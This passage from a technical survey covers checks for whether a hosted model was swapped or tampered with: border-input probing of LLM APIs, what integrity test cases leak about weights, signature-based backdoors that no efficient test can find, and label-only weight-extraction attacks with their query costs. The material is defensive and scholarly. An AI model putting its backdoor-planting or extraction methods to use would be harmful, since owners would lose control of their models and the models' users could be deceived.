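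The checker sends each prompt up to 100 times and flags tampering if a token outside the recorded list turns up sooner than chance would allow, or if the proportions of the listed tokens change in a way that a different temperature cannot explain. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and changing it raises every recorded probability to the same power, then rescales the results to add up to one. With five prompts, Hu and colleagues detected at least 96% of cases of each kind of tampering on five models, with false alarms in at most 0.54% of checks. Five prompts can take up to 500 queries, however, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for five queries to an image classifier. Making 100 prompts for a model with seven billion weights took about eight hours on two graphics processors.

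In *ESF*, Bai and colleagues improved detection with a small set of prompts by choosing ones that differ as much as possible in the model's internal representation. In one experiment, two prompts chosen this way detected 88.2% of poisoned models, against 61.6% for two chosen at random. They also tried making the tests less conspicuous by requiring the prompts to stay close to natural sentences. With this constraint, one prompt detected 27.6% of cases and five detected 93.4%, both below the lowest rates in their main experiments.

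Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, went back to ties and removed most of the randomness instead. Their method works at a temperature close to zero. A model divides its scores by the temperature T before applying softmax, so if one of two leading tokens is ahead by δ, the model picks it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T)).

If two tokens are exactly tied, each has probability one half at any temperature. If tampering then raises one token's logit by 0.01, its probability at T = 1 rises only to 0.5025, and a user would need tens of thousands of samples to notice. At T = 0.001, it rises to 0.99995. If the tokens were not tied to begin with, lowering the temperature makes a small change harder to detect, because the leading token wins every time both before and after the change.

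Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and the arithmetic on a busy server varies slightly between runs, so a near-tie can produce different answers. A user can find near-ties by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open models and found between 105 and 1,182 of these "border inputs" per model. They record 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a baseline, then later send the prompts again and compare the answers.

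The simplest rule would raise an alarm whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With only three new answers, that rule would often be wrong, because an unaltered model with two equally likely tokens gives the same one all three times in a quarter of cases. Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the token proportions had moved and averaged this over five prompts. They scored the method by the chance that an altered model looks more suspicious than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It reached 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. It still scored 0.87 when the model had been altered by a single step of further training. The method of Gao and colleagues, run at zero temperature, cost $67 to reach 0.88.

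The method also worked on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. In a separate trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a seven-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. An alarm does not show what changed or whether the change is harmful, since new default instructions or different hardware can also shift the answers.

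These checks need nothing from the owner, but they compare the model only with its own earlier behaviour. If the host had substituted another model before the first query, the baseline would describe the substitute. A test case from the owner avoids this problem because it includes the original model's answer. The scanner firm could make a similar baseline for its classifier by blending a benign photograph with a malignant one and adjusting the mixture until the label flips, but it would have to do this on the day of delivery. After two years of updates and an outside repair, only the owner can supply the original classifier's answers.

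## How much a test case gives away

An owner that supplies test cases gives the user some information about the weights. The amount depends on the size of the model, how the owner made the tests, and what the user could have found out without them.

### Two points fix a line

Take again the lesion classifier that uses only a mole's width w and irregularity r. Before seeing any tests, the user knows only that the decision boundary is some straight line

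a₁w + a₂r + b = 0,

with unknown weights a₁ and a₂ and an unknown bias b. Suppose the owner supplies two moles that lie exactly on the boundary, (4, 6) and (7, 3). Each gives the user an equation:

4a₁ + 6a₂ + b = 0

7a₁ + 3a₂ + b = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a₁ = a₂, and substituting back gives b = −10a₁. The boundary is therefore w + r = 10. The label of any one point off the line shows which side is malignant. Only the size of a₁ remains unknown, and it affects the probabilities but not the labels. A mole with w + r = 11 is malignant with probability 0.73 if a₁ is 1, and 0.95 if a₁ is 3.

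Ordinary labelled moles only limit where the line can be. Suppose the user knows that (4, 5.9) and (7, 2.9) are benign and that (4, 6.1) and (7, 3.1) are malignant. The line has to pass between the two moles at 4 and between the two at 7, so its slope lies between −1.07 and −0.93, and it crosses the vertical axis between 9.63 and 10.37. Those four moles are unusually well placed. If the user knew only that (2, 2) is benign and (8, 8) is malignant, the line could run in almost any direction.

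Real test cases usually lie near the boundary instead of exactly on it. Suppose the owner supplies (4, 5.9), labelled benign, and (7, 3.1), labelled malignant. Based on the labels alone, the boundary could even be vertical. But a user who knows that the owner picked both moles for being close to the boundary can estimate it by drawing a line through them. The line's slope of −0.93 and vertical intercept of 9.63 are fairly close to the true values. The user learned most of this from knowing how the owner chose the moles, and very little from their labels.

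If the points are inexact, their spacing also matters. When the two points are close together, at (5, 5) and (5.1, 4.9), an error of up to 0.01 in each one's irregularity allows any slope from −1.2 to −0.8.

### Four equations out of 3,072

A linear classifier with d inputs has d weights and a bias. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so d numbers are enough to describe it. Each point known to lie exactly on the boundary gives one equation, and d such points determine the boundary if no point's equation follows from the others. In three dimensions, for example, three points on one line are not enough, because a plane can still rotate around that line.

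A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Even if the model is linear, four boundary points therefore fix four of the 3,072 degrees of freedom, or 0.13%.

The four edge-points that *AID* uses give more equations, nine each, because each point is a tie between all ten classes. But a linear classifier with ten classes also has more unknowns. It has 30,730 weights and biases, and 27,656 degrees of freedom remain after discounting changes that leave every label the same. Four exact edge-points would fix 36 of them, which is again 0.13%.

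The labels add little information. Four labels from ten classes have 10,000 possible outcomes, so they carry at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, whereas storing 27,656 numbers at 32 bits each takes about 885,000 bits.

### Why a neural network needs many more points

A ReLU network behaves like one linear formula as long as no unit switches between passing on its sum and outputting zero. When a unit switches, the formula changes and the decision boundary can bend.

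Add one such unit to the lesion classifier, so that its score becomes

w + r + 2 max(0, w − 6) − 10.

For moles up to 6 wide, the boundary is still w + r = 10, and the user can again work this out from two points on it, such as (2, 8) and (4, 6). The point (7, 3) is on the same line but not on the boundary, because the network gives this mole a score of 2 and classifies it as malignant. Beyond a width of 6, the boundary is 3w + r = 22, and the user needs two more points, such as (6.5, 2.5) and (7, 1), to find it. The two lines cross at (6, 4), which also shows the user that the unit switches at a width of 6.

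A large network has very many patches, but they share the same weights, so a copyist need not learn each one from scratch. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that a ReLU network has as many degrees of freedom as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. The result holds for every design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. The subtraction accounts for the rescaling described earlier, which changes a unit's weights but not the network's answers. A small network with 3,072 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 308,310 parameters and therefore 308,210 degrees of freedom.

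*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for a finite list of inputs to fix the weights. The condition requires at least as many output numbers as the network has degrees of freedom. A user who sees all ten scores gets ten numbers per input, so for this small network the condition requires at least 30,821 inputs. The equations these numbers give must also be independent, which an owner can check by computing the rank of a matrix of gradients.

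Bona-Pellissier and colleagues suggest that a supplier could also use such conditions defensively, to confirm that a set of inputs does not determine the weights. This requires computing the rank of a second, much larger matrix, and they left open how to do that efficiently.

Their guarantee is local, so it rules out only other weights close to the true ones, and a distant set of weights might still give the same answers. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives a global result for networks that meet certain conditions, but it assumes that the copyist knows the network's output throughout a whole region of inputs, which no finite set of tests can provide. For some networks, even that knowledge doesn't determine the weights. Grillo and Montúfar constructed networks with no superfluous units whose weights can vary, beyond simple rescaling, without changing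 any answer.

These counts help explain how a small test set can catch most tampering without revealing enough to copy the model. Thirty of Luo and colleagues' tests reach 92% of the weights in their photograph network, but thirty answers with ten scores each supply at most 300 equations. A random change to the weights will almost certainly break at least one of these equations, whereas copying the model requires as many equations as the model has degrees of freedom. The same is true of the two-measurement classifier. If the user can see whether (5, 5) is still an exact tie, that point exposes every change to the line except a rotation around it, but reveals nothing about the line's direction.

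### When the route gives away the weights

Counting equations assumes that the user learns only that a test case lies on the boundary. The way the owner made it can reveal much more. The shortest route from any point to a straight boundary runs at right angles to the boundary, which is also the direction of the weights. From a point x, the step is

δ = −(a·x + b) a / ‖a‖²,

where a is the list of weights. The mole (3, 3) has a score of −4, so the step is (2, 2) and leads to (5, 5). A user who knows both moles can subtract one from the other, see that the two weights are equal, and recover the whole line from one test case. With 3,072 inputs, the same subtraction recovers all 3,072 weights up to a common factor. DeepFool, an attack that Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used to measure how far images are from the boundary,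 applies this step repeatedly to a linear approximation of the network.

Several of the methods in earlier sections also follow gradients from a starting image. If the starting image is a natural image from a public collection, a user might find it by searching the collection for the closest match to the test image. Luo and colleagues' synthetic tests start from a blank image, so the user does not have to search for it.

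In a real network, the difference between the two images reflects the gradients used to get from one to the other, and each gradient mixes weights from many layers. Rounding to whole pixel values removes more information. One image should therefore reveal a much smaller share of a network than of a linear model, though possibly more than a single equation. An owner can avoid this leak by finding boundary points without gradients, such as by blending two photographs until the label changes.

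### What a user can find alone

The user can blend inputs in the same way. Suppose the user starts with a benign mole at (2, 2) and a malignant one at (8, 5), and queries the midpoint, (5, 3.5). It is benign, so the user next tries the middle of the second half, (6.5, 4.25), which is malignant. Each query halves the remaining interval. After 20 queries, the interval has shrunk around the boundary point (6, 4) to less than a millionth of its original length, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A second search of 20 queries, between (2, 2) and (5, 8), leads to (4, 6). The user has recovered the line through these two points with 40 queries and no help from the owner.

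Photographs have whole-number pixel values, but the number of queries needed is about the same. One 32-by-32 photograph can be turned into another by changing one colour value by one level at a time, in at most 255 × 3,072 = 783,360 steps. Twenty queries are enough to find a step at which the label changes.

Adding random noise to a photograph works less well. Mickisch and colleagues note that the boundary is close to most images in only a few directions, so noise rarely changes the label. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used an optimiser with access to the network to find these directions for CIFAR-10 images. In an ordinarily trained network, they could follow about fifty such directions, all at right angles to each other, before the changes to the image became noticeable. They then used a binary search to locate the boundary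 along random mixtures of these directions.

They also measured how sharply the boundary curves and found it flatter between two test images than near inputs optimised to fool the network. The points a user finds by blending photographs may therefore be better for predicting where the boundary runs nearby.

Finding the 3,072 boundary points for a linear model takes 61,440 queries, at 20 queries per point. The scanner firm can query its component without limit, and at a hundred images a second it would need about ten minutes. Four boundary points from the owner would save it 80 queries, and four ten-way ties, which give nine equations each, would save about 720. So the owner's tests disclose little extra to a user with unlimited queries, provided they do not also reveal how the owner made them.

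The leak from test cases matters more when queries are scarce. If a hosted service allowed 1,000 queries a month, a user could find 50 boundary points a month, so a package of 500 would save the user ten months of searching. A user who blends ordinary photographs might also never activate the weights that Luo and colleagues found inactive on every training image. The owner's synthetic tests activate many of those weights and show the user what kind of input to try.

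### Tests that single out one model

Every altered model would fail a perfect test set. To build one, the owner first has to choose a class of possible models, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. If the tests reject every model in that class except the original, only the original fits the recorded answers, so anyone holding the tests could, in principle, work out which model it is.

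Learning theorists call such a set a teaching set or a specifying set. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class C as

TD(C) = max over models c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

It is the number of labelled examples needed to single out the hardest model in the class.

For a simple classifier this number can be tiny. Suppose the scanner measures width and irregularity in whole numbers from 0 to 10, which makes 121 possible moles. The classifier labels (0, 10) and (10, 0) benign, and (1, 10) and (10, 1) malignant. Any straight line that agrees with these four labels gives the other 117 moles the same labels as the original classifier. *On the minimal teaching sets of two-dimensional threshold functions* (Alekseyev, Basova and Zolotykh, 2013) reports that three or four points are always enough on a grid like this,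 and that the average approaches 3.5 as the grid grows. From these labels the user knows every answer the component can give, although the weights are still slightly uncertain, since a cut-off of 10.5 would give the same labels as a cut-off of 10.

*On Specifying Boolean Functions by Labelled Examples* (Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor, 1995) studied linear classifiers whose inputs are all yes-or-no answers. According to the summary of its results in *On Boolean threshold functions with minimum specification number* (Lozin, Zamaraev and colleagues, 2022), at least n + 1 labelled examples are needed to specify a classifier that depends on all n of its inputs, and in the worst case a classifier needs all 2ⁿ possible examples.

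Distinguishing a linear rule based on 20 warning signs from every other such rule can take as few as 21 labelled examples or as many as 1,048,576. A rule that calls a patient's mole malignant if it shows any of the signs needs 21: a mole with no signs, labelled benign, and one mole for each sign on its own, labelled malignant. These are all borderline cases, in which adding or removing a single sign flips the label. A rule that calls every mole benign needs all 1,048,576 combinations of signs, because for each combination some other linear rule differs from it on that combination alone.

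Goldman and Kearns use the same idea to build a class in which the test set must contain every possible input. Each rival differs from the original on exactly one input, so leaving out an input means accepting its rival. A trojan that responds to one exact image is a rival of this kind, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32-by-32 colour images. Goldman and Kearns also show that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, in which each test "covers" the rivals it rejects. A standard shortcut for that problem is to pick whichever item adds the most new coverage, as Luo and colleagues did with weights.

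A test set can give away more than the teaching dimension measures. Goldman and Kearns require that every learner who fits the labels arrive at the right model, which prevents a teacher from hiding a code in the choice of examples. A user who knows how the owner computed the tests can also learn from the choice of examples. In the earlier example, the user recovered the line by subtracting one mole from another, which takes fewer labelled examples than any teaching set for a line.

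### Testing and copying finite-state machines

The link between complete tests and identification also appears in software testing. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and it moves between them and produces outputs in response to inputs. Engineers use these machines to describe systems such as locks and network protocols. A conformance test checks whether a sealed device behaves like the machine in its specification.

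*On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference* (Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues, 2005) compares these tests with methods for inferring an unknown machine from its behaviour. It defines a conformance test suite as complete if any machine that passes it, and has no more states than the specification, must have the same structure as the specification. Anyone who has such a suite and its correct answers can therefore infer the machine. Conversely, if only one machine of the smallest possible size fits a set of observations, that set is a complete test suite for that machine.

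A lamp with one button is off at first, on after one press, and off again after two. If the lamp has at most two states, only an ordinary on-off switch fits. If it might have three, it could also be a lamp that comes on once and then stays off for good. A third press would rule that out, but a lamp with four states could still stay on after the fourth. With ten buttons, each extra press multiplies the possible sequences by ten. For a machine meant to have n states and k possible inputs, standard test suites grow roughly as n²k if it has no extra states, but exponentially with the number of extra states it might have.

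In general, finding the smallest machine that fits a set of observations is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Conformance tests avoid this difficulty because testers systematically bring the device into each state, try every input, and then apply further inputs that tell the states apart. A copyist can put the results in a table and treat starting sequences that get the same responses as leading to the same state. Berg and colleagues show that suites built in certain standard ways produce exactly the tables that learning algorithms use, so a copyist can read off the machine directly. Vaandrager's *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness* later generalised the classic proof that such suites are complete, using only the observations the suite produces, which are also all a learner has.

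### When the model is identifiable but hard to compute

Even if a test set determines a neural network, it might be infeasible to compute the network from it. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) shows that fitting a two-layer ReLU network to given data, even with just two inputs and two outputs, is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers believe this is harder than any NP-complete problem.

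Being able to choose the queries does not always make a network easy to learn. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) includes a proof based on pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Small ReLU networks can compute these functions, so an efficient method of learning every network of that size from queries would break the functions' security. Under one common assumption, networks of depth six are already too hard to learn efficiently in general.

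Both results concern worst cases. A network trained on photographs is unlikely to behave like a cipher, and extraction attacks have recovered the weights of some real networks. Still, the results rule out any general method that turns a complete test set into a working copy.

Practical test sets are far from complete. Published ones range from *AID*'s four images to the 500 prompts that Bai and colleagues used with language models, while even the small network above has 308,210 degrees of freedom. Many other models would therefore pass the same tests. This limits what the tests disclose about the owner's model, but it also means that they can miss some alterations.

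### Alterations that no efficient test finds

Some alterations escape any test set an owner could realistically compute. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that has an outside company train its loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, so that changing a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. The company could then sell this service to the bank's customers.

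The method relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code, called a signature, for a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The altered classifier checks whether certain details of an application form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original would.

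A tester would have to submit a valid signature to expose the alteration, which means forging one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two models differ, even if it can query both. Such inputs do exist, and a complete test set would have to contain one, so no owner can efficiently compute a complete test set for a class that includes models altered this way.

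An attacker can alter any classifier in this way, and the backdoor can survive further training. But the attacker has to add the signature check to the model, so the result applies to someone who can replace or rebuild the model, not to random memory faults or ordinary compression. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor, in which the user adds random noise to each input before classifying it. This can disrupt the hidden signal, but only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design larger changes that survive it.

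For two simpler ways of training a model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights. That tester has no original to compare with and has to judge whether the model was trained honestly. An owner who kept a copy of the original weights could compare the two sets number by number and find any change at once. The scanner firm can't do this because its component is sealed.

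## Experiments in rebuilding a model from its answers

No published experiment appears to have rebuilt a model from a set of integrity tests. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a model's owner explains its decisions by showing users inputs just across the decision boundary. Other researchers have recovered a model's weights by querying it millions or billions of times, which shows how much someone can learn from boundary points they choose themselves.

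### Explanations that cross the boundary

Suppose a lender's model rejects an application, and the lender tells the applicant that an extra $10,000 of income would have been enough. The amended application is a counterfactual explanation, an input similar to the original that gets the opposite answer. Like an owner who supplies edge-points, a lender who gives out counterfactuals reveals points near the model's decision boundary.

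In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) worked out how the accuracy of a copy depends on the number of counterfactuals. They first assume that the lender always returns the closest input with the opposite answer. Each rejected application and its counterfactual then form a pair like the earlier moles at (3, 3) and (5, 5), where the step from one to the other revealed a straight boundary. If the boundary is curved, a pair reveals one point on it and the boundary's direction there.

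Lenders explain rejections but not approvals, so a copyist needs only one rejection to get the pair required to copy a flat boundary. If the model rejects a tenth of all possible applications, a copyist who sends random ones needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one rejection.

A curved boundary takes more. Suppose the approved region has a smooth edge with no dents. Each pair then gives the copyist a flat surface that touches the region without cutting into it, and the surfaces together form a many-sided box around the region. Extra counterfactuals make the box fit more tightly. With d features and a large number n of counterfactuals, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree shrinks at least as fast as

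n^(−2/(d − 1)).

With three features, doubling the number of counterfactuals halves the error. With 21 features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many counterfactuals, and with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph, about 10⁴⁶² times as many.

That last figure overstates how safe an image model is. The formula measures error over every possible input, and almost all possible images look like static, so a copy could be accurate on photographs despite large errors on static. The error also fell faster than the formula predicts when Dissanayake and Dutta tried the method on spherical boundaries.

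The boundary of a ReLU network usually does have dents. For these networks, the two researchers divide the space of inputs into cells so small that the boundary is flat inside nearly all of them, and one counterfactual in each cell is then enough. If the boundary passes through k cells, and v is the smallest share of inputs whose counterfactual lands in any one cell, then n random queries succeed with probability of at least

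1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ.

With 1,000 cells, v can be at most 0.001, because the cells divide the inputs among them. In that best case, about 9,900 queries guarantee a 95% chance of success. If one cell receives only one input in a million, the same guarantee requires about 9.9 million. The formula explains why complicated boundaries are harder to copy, but it doesn't give an owner a safe query limit, because Dissanayake and Dutta have no exact way to calculate k or v for a real network.

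### Copies made from 400 queries

The experiments used small networks, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, trained on four public datasets about income, reoffending and credit. The attacker sent 400 inputs and received a label for each, plus a counterfactual for every rejection, then trained its own network on the results.

An earlier attack by Aïvodji and colleagues treated the counterfactuals as ordinary approved applications. Training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the examples, so the copy's boundary ended up too far into the rejected region. Dissanayake and Dutta changed the training rule to penalise the copy only when it gives a counterfactual less than a 50% chance of approval. The copy then has no reason to leave a gap on that side. Agreement with the original on held-out data rose on all four datasets:

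| Dataset | Earlier attack | New rule | New rule, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit card default) | 89% | 99% | 97% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 91% | 96% | 95% |

In the last column, the copy had an extra hidden layer, which made little difference. This kind of copying therefore doesn't depend on knowing the model's structure. It produces a high-fidelity copy rather than the original weights, but such a copy may be enough for theft or reconnaissance.

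Both attacks in the table use counterfactuals, so the gap between them measures how much the training rule helps, not how much an attacker gains from having counterfactuals at all. Agreement on yes-or-no decisions can also be high even when the copy has learned little about how the original decides. If a lender's model approves 80% of applications, a copy that approves every application will agree with it 80% of the time.

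The counterfactuals did not have to be the closest possible. With 200 queries on the home equity data, exact counterfactuals gave 96% agreement, and so did real approved applications chosen for being nearest to the rejected one. Counterfactuals from an autoencoder gave only 82%. PublicCheck also makes its tests with an autoencoder, but it deliberately keeps them close to the boundary, so the 82% offers an owner little reassurance.

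An integrity test discloses less than a counterfactual in that its user normally sees only the end point, while the copyist in these experiments also chose the starting input. Test sets are often smaller too. *AID*, for example, needs at most four images. Bai and colleagues used 500 prompts, which is similar to the number of queries here, but their language models had up to eight billion weights, and the lender's network had 30 hidden units. Small models are more at risk, because a few hundred tests for a network like the lender's would come close to the conditions of this experiment, especially if users could guess the starting inputs.

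### How a bend reveals a unit's weights

A copyist who wants the weights themselves can look for places where a unit switches on or off. Take the earlier lesion classifier with one hidden unit, whose score is

w + r + 2 max(0, w − 6) − 10.

If the component returns this score, the copyist can hold the irregularity r fixed and slowly increase the width w. The score rises by 1 for each unit of width until w reaches 6, and by 3 after that. This increase of 2 in the slope is the product of the weight going into the hidden unit (1) and the weight coming out of it (2). Varying r instead produces no jump in slope, so the hidden unit must not depend on irregularity.

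In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these jumps to recover whole networks. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the process there. On a digit classifier with 128 hidden units and about 100,000 parameters, the attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003.

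The attack needed the model's exact numerical output, which few services return. It also did not determine on which side of its switching point each unit is active. In deeper networks, the researchers had to try combinations of sides, and every extra unit doubled the number of combinations. By 2024 others had found a fast way to determine the active side, but it still needed full outputs. Researchers in the field generally regarded returning only labels as a defence.

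With labels alone, the copyist can't measure the slope but can still trace the boundary. Tracing the lesion classifier's boundary reveals the bend at (6, 4). A unit must switch there, so the line on which it switches passes through (6, 4), though one bend doesn't give the line's direction. Suppose the classifier had a third answer, "refer to a specialist", and the boundary of that region bent at (6, 1). If the same unit caused both bends, it switches along the line w = 6, and the copyist has the unit's weights up to a common factor.

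The same reasoning works with thousands of inputs. Two flat pieces of the boundary meet along an edge that lies in the surface where some unit switches. With only one edge known, the surface could still rotate around it, like a door on its hinge, but a second edge from the same unit fixes its orientation.

### Label-only attacks since 2024

The first label-only attack to recover weights did not follow bends. In 2024 Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, collected boundary points by binary search and measured the direction of the flat piece around each one. They showed that n + 1 suitable pieces give away every weight in a network with n hidden units. The copyist doesn't know which pieces are the suitable ones, so it has to try combinations, and the work grows roughly as

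n × 2^(n² + n + k),

where k is the number of hidden layers. With four units in one layer, this is about eight million steps. With ten, it is more than 10³⁴.

The experiments therefore stopped at four hidden units. Rebuilding a network with two hidden units, trained to tell two digits apart, took 1.1 to 1.3 million queries. Rebuilding one trained on a pair of photographed objects, such as cats and birds, took 4.2 to 5.1 million. The largest network, which was untrained and had 25,120 inputs and about 100,000 parameters, took about 107 million. Each attack finished within several hours on a single processor core.

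*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) uses the bends in the boundary to copy a network. "Polynomial time" means that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of multiplying with every added unit. The attack finds a boundary point, follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends, and measures the direction of the flat piece on each side. It then works out which bends belong to the same unit. Two bends made by the same first-layer unit fit inside a single flat surface, which bends from different units almost never do.

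To find a unit's active side, the copyist moves the input away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend on each side. An active unit adds its own changes to what later layers receive, so later units tend to switch sooner on that side. In the attacked network, signals in later layers changed on average only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side as on the inactive side, so the copyist has to take a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends for each unit.

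Carlini and colleagues recovered all 935,370 parameters of a network with 832 hidden units in four layers, usually to at least 18 bits of precision. The network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 52% accuracy. Finding the weights up to their signs took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and they estimated that the signs would take another 8.5 hours. But they took shortcuts that a real copyist could not. They calculated the direction of each flat piece from the weights they were supposed to be finding, did not count the time needed to group the bends, and assumed at each layer that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the separate steps work, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could have carried them out.

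*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, October 2025) challenged the claim in the earlier paper's title. The attack can find a unit only if the unit switches between active and inactive. In 20-layer networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, Ito and colleagues found units that were active for nearly every input. The chance of catching the rarest switches with a random input shrank exponentially with depth, so the number of random inputs typically needed grew exponentially. The measurements used random noise as input, so a more directed search might do better.

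The copy can omit a unit that is never active without harm, because the unit contributes nothing to the answer. An always-active unit does contribute, so omitting it distorts the estimates for the next layer. Collecting more bends reduces this error, but not below a certain level.

Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy. A unit that never switches off passes its sum through unchanged, so the copyist can treat it as part of the next layer's arithmetic. The copyist can then work out the combined contribution of all such units from the bends made by the next layer. The method recovered this contribution almost exactly in test networks with one, two and thirteen always-active units in a layer. The copy is correct as long as those units stay active. At the time, they described both their attack and the one it repaired as entirely theoretical, because rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

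### The 2026 replies

The 2025 experiment had left out the step of grouping the bends by unit. The original method compares bends in pairs, and each comparison involves heavy matrix arithmetic. In August 2026, Chen, Tang and colleagues showed in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* how to roughly estimate a unit's weights from a single bend. Two bends from the same unit give nearly parallel estimates, and a computer can check for this almost instantly. For 2,000 bends, this cut the grouping time from about 847 hours to one minute.

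They then attacked a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 units, using only its labels. The first layer took about 21 million queries and three minutes, and the second took 1.8 billion queries and a little over four hours. After 4.9 billion queries and more than six hours on the third layer, they had recovered 26 of its 64 units. These results give the weights up to sign. For the 935,370-parameter network, they again used the weights to find bends, but did the rest without them. They recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the 256 units in the second layer in 4.2 hours. They estimate that the 2025 grouping method would have taken about 94 years for the first layer alone.

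They also made the first label-only attack on a convolutional network with max-pooling. A convolutional network slides the same small set of weights across an image, so bends from different positions all help to recover those weights. Max-pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Recovering the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, took 2.1 billion queries and 12.7 hours. The attack matters to owners of image models because most of the other attacks worked only on networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

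Two papers from September 2026 deal with the signs. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 voting method was right only about 53% of the time in the deeper layers of one network, barely better than chance. That left so many signs in doubt that an attacker would have had to try up to 2⁵² combinations, and up to 2⁸² on a second network. The paper's own method compares the two flat pieces at each bend. The active side is steeper on average because the unit's weights add to its slope. Combined with an exact method for part of the problem, this recovered all 512 signs in one network and all 320 in the other. The attack on the smaller network took about 440 million queries, but it started from the correct weights of all earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the current one.

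In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) found signs without extra queries by reusing the measurements the copyist had already made at each bend. With 50 bends per unit, they got 506 of 510 signs right in a digit classifier. They then ran the whole attack on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, using only labels and the known architecture. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Carlini and colleagues had meanwhile added a complete run to a newer version of their 2025 paper, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

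All of these attacks assume that the copyist knows how many layers the model has and how large each one is. They differ a great deal in what else they take for granted:

| Attack | Hidden units | Parts recovered | Help beyond labels and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 128 | all weights | exact numerical outputs |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 4 | all weights | none |
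| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | 832 | all weights, in separate steps | the model's weights, as a shortcut |
| Chen and colleagues, August 2026 | 256 | two layers and part of a third, without signs | none |
| Tang and colleagues, September 2026 | 512 | signs only | all earlier layers and the unsigned weights |
| Ito and colleagues, September 2026 | 96 | a working copy of the whole network | none |

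The largest trained network copied from labels alone, without shortcuts, grew from two hidden units to 96 in two years. Commercial image classifiers are still much larger.

### What the scanner firm could do with these attacks

The firm would first have to learn the component's architecture, which the owner has sealed along with the weights. The attacks also depend on the copyist being able to send any numbers as inputs, and the 2024 attack located boundary points to within 10⁻¹² or less. Each colour value in a photograph has only 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is about 0.004. If the component accepts only ordinary photographs, none of these attacks would work on it as published.

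Even if the query interface accepts arbitrary numbers, measuring the direction of one flat piece takes a separate search for almost every input value. For a model with 3,072 inputs and 40 queries per search, measuring the two pieces at a bend takes about 250,000 queries. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 bends in their 2026 attack on the first two layers of the large network. Measuring the pieces at that many bends through ordinary queries would take about 25 billion queries, or eight years at a hundred images a second. Faster hardware or a better way of measuring directions would shorten this.

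An owner's test cases would hardly change the number of queries a copyist needs. A boundary point lets the copyist skip the first search, which takes the fewest queries, but the copyist still has to find the bends and measure the directions. A test that switched off a unit that is otherwise always active would help more, because it would reveal a switch that random queries might never find. Luo and colleagues' synthetic tests instead switch on rarely used units, which a copyist can usually ignore.

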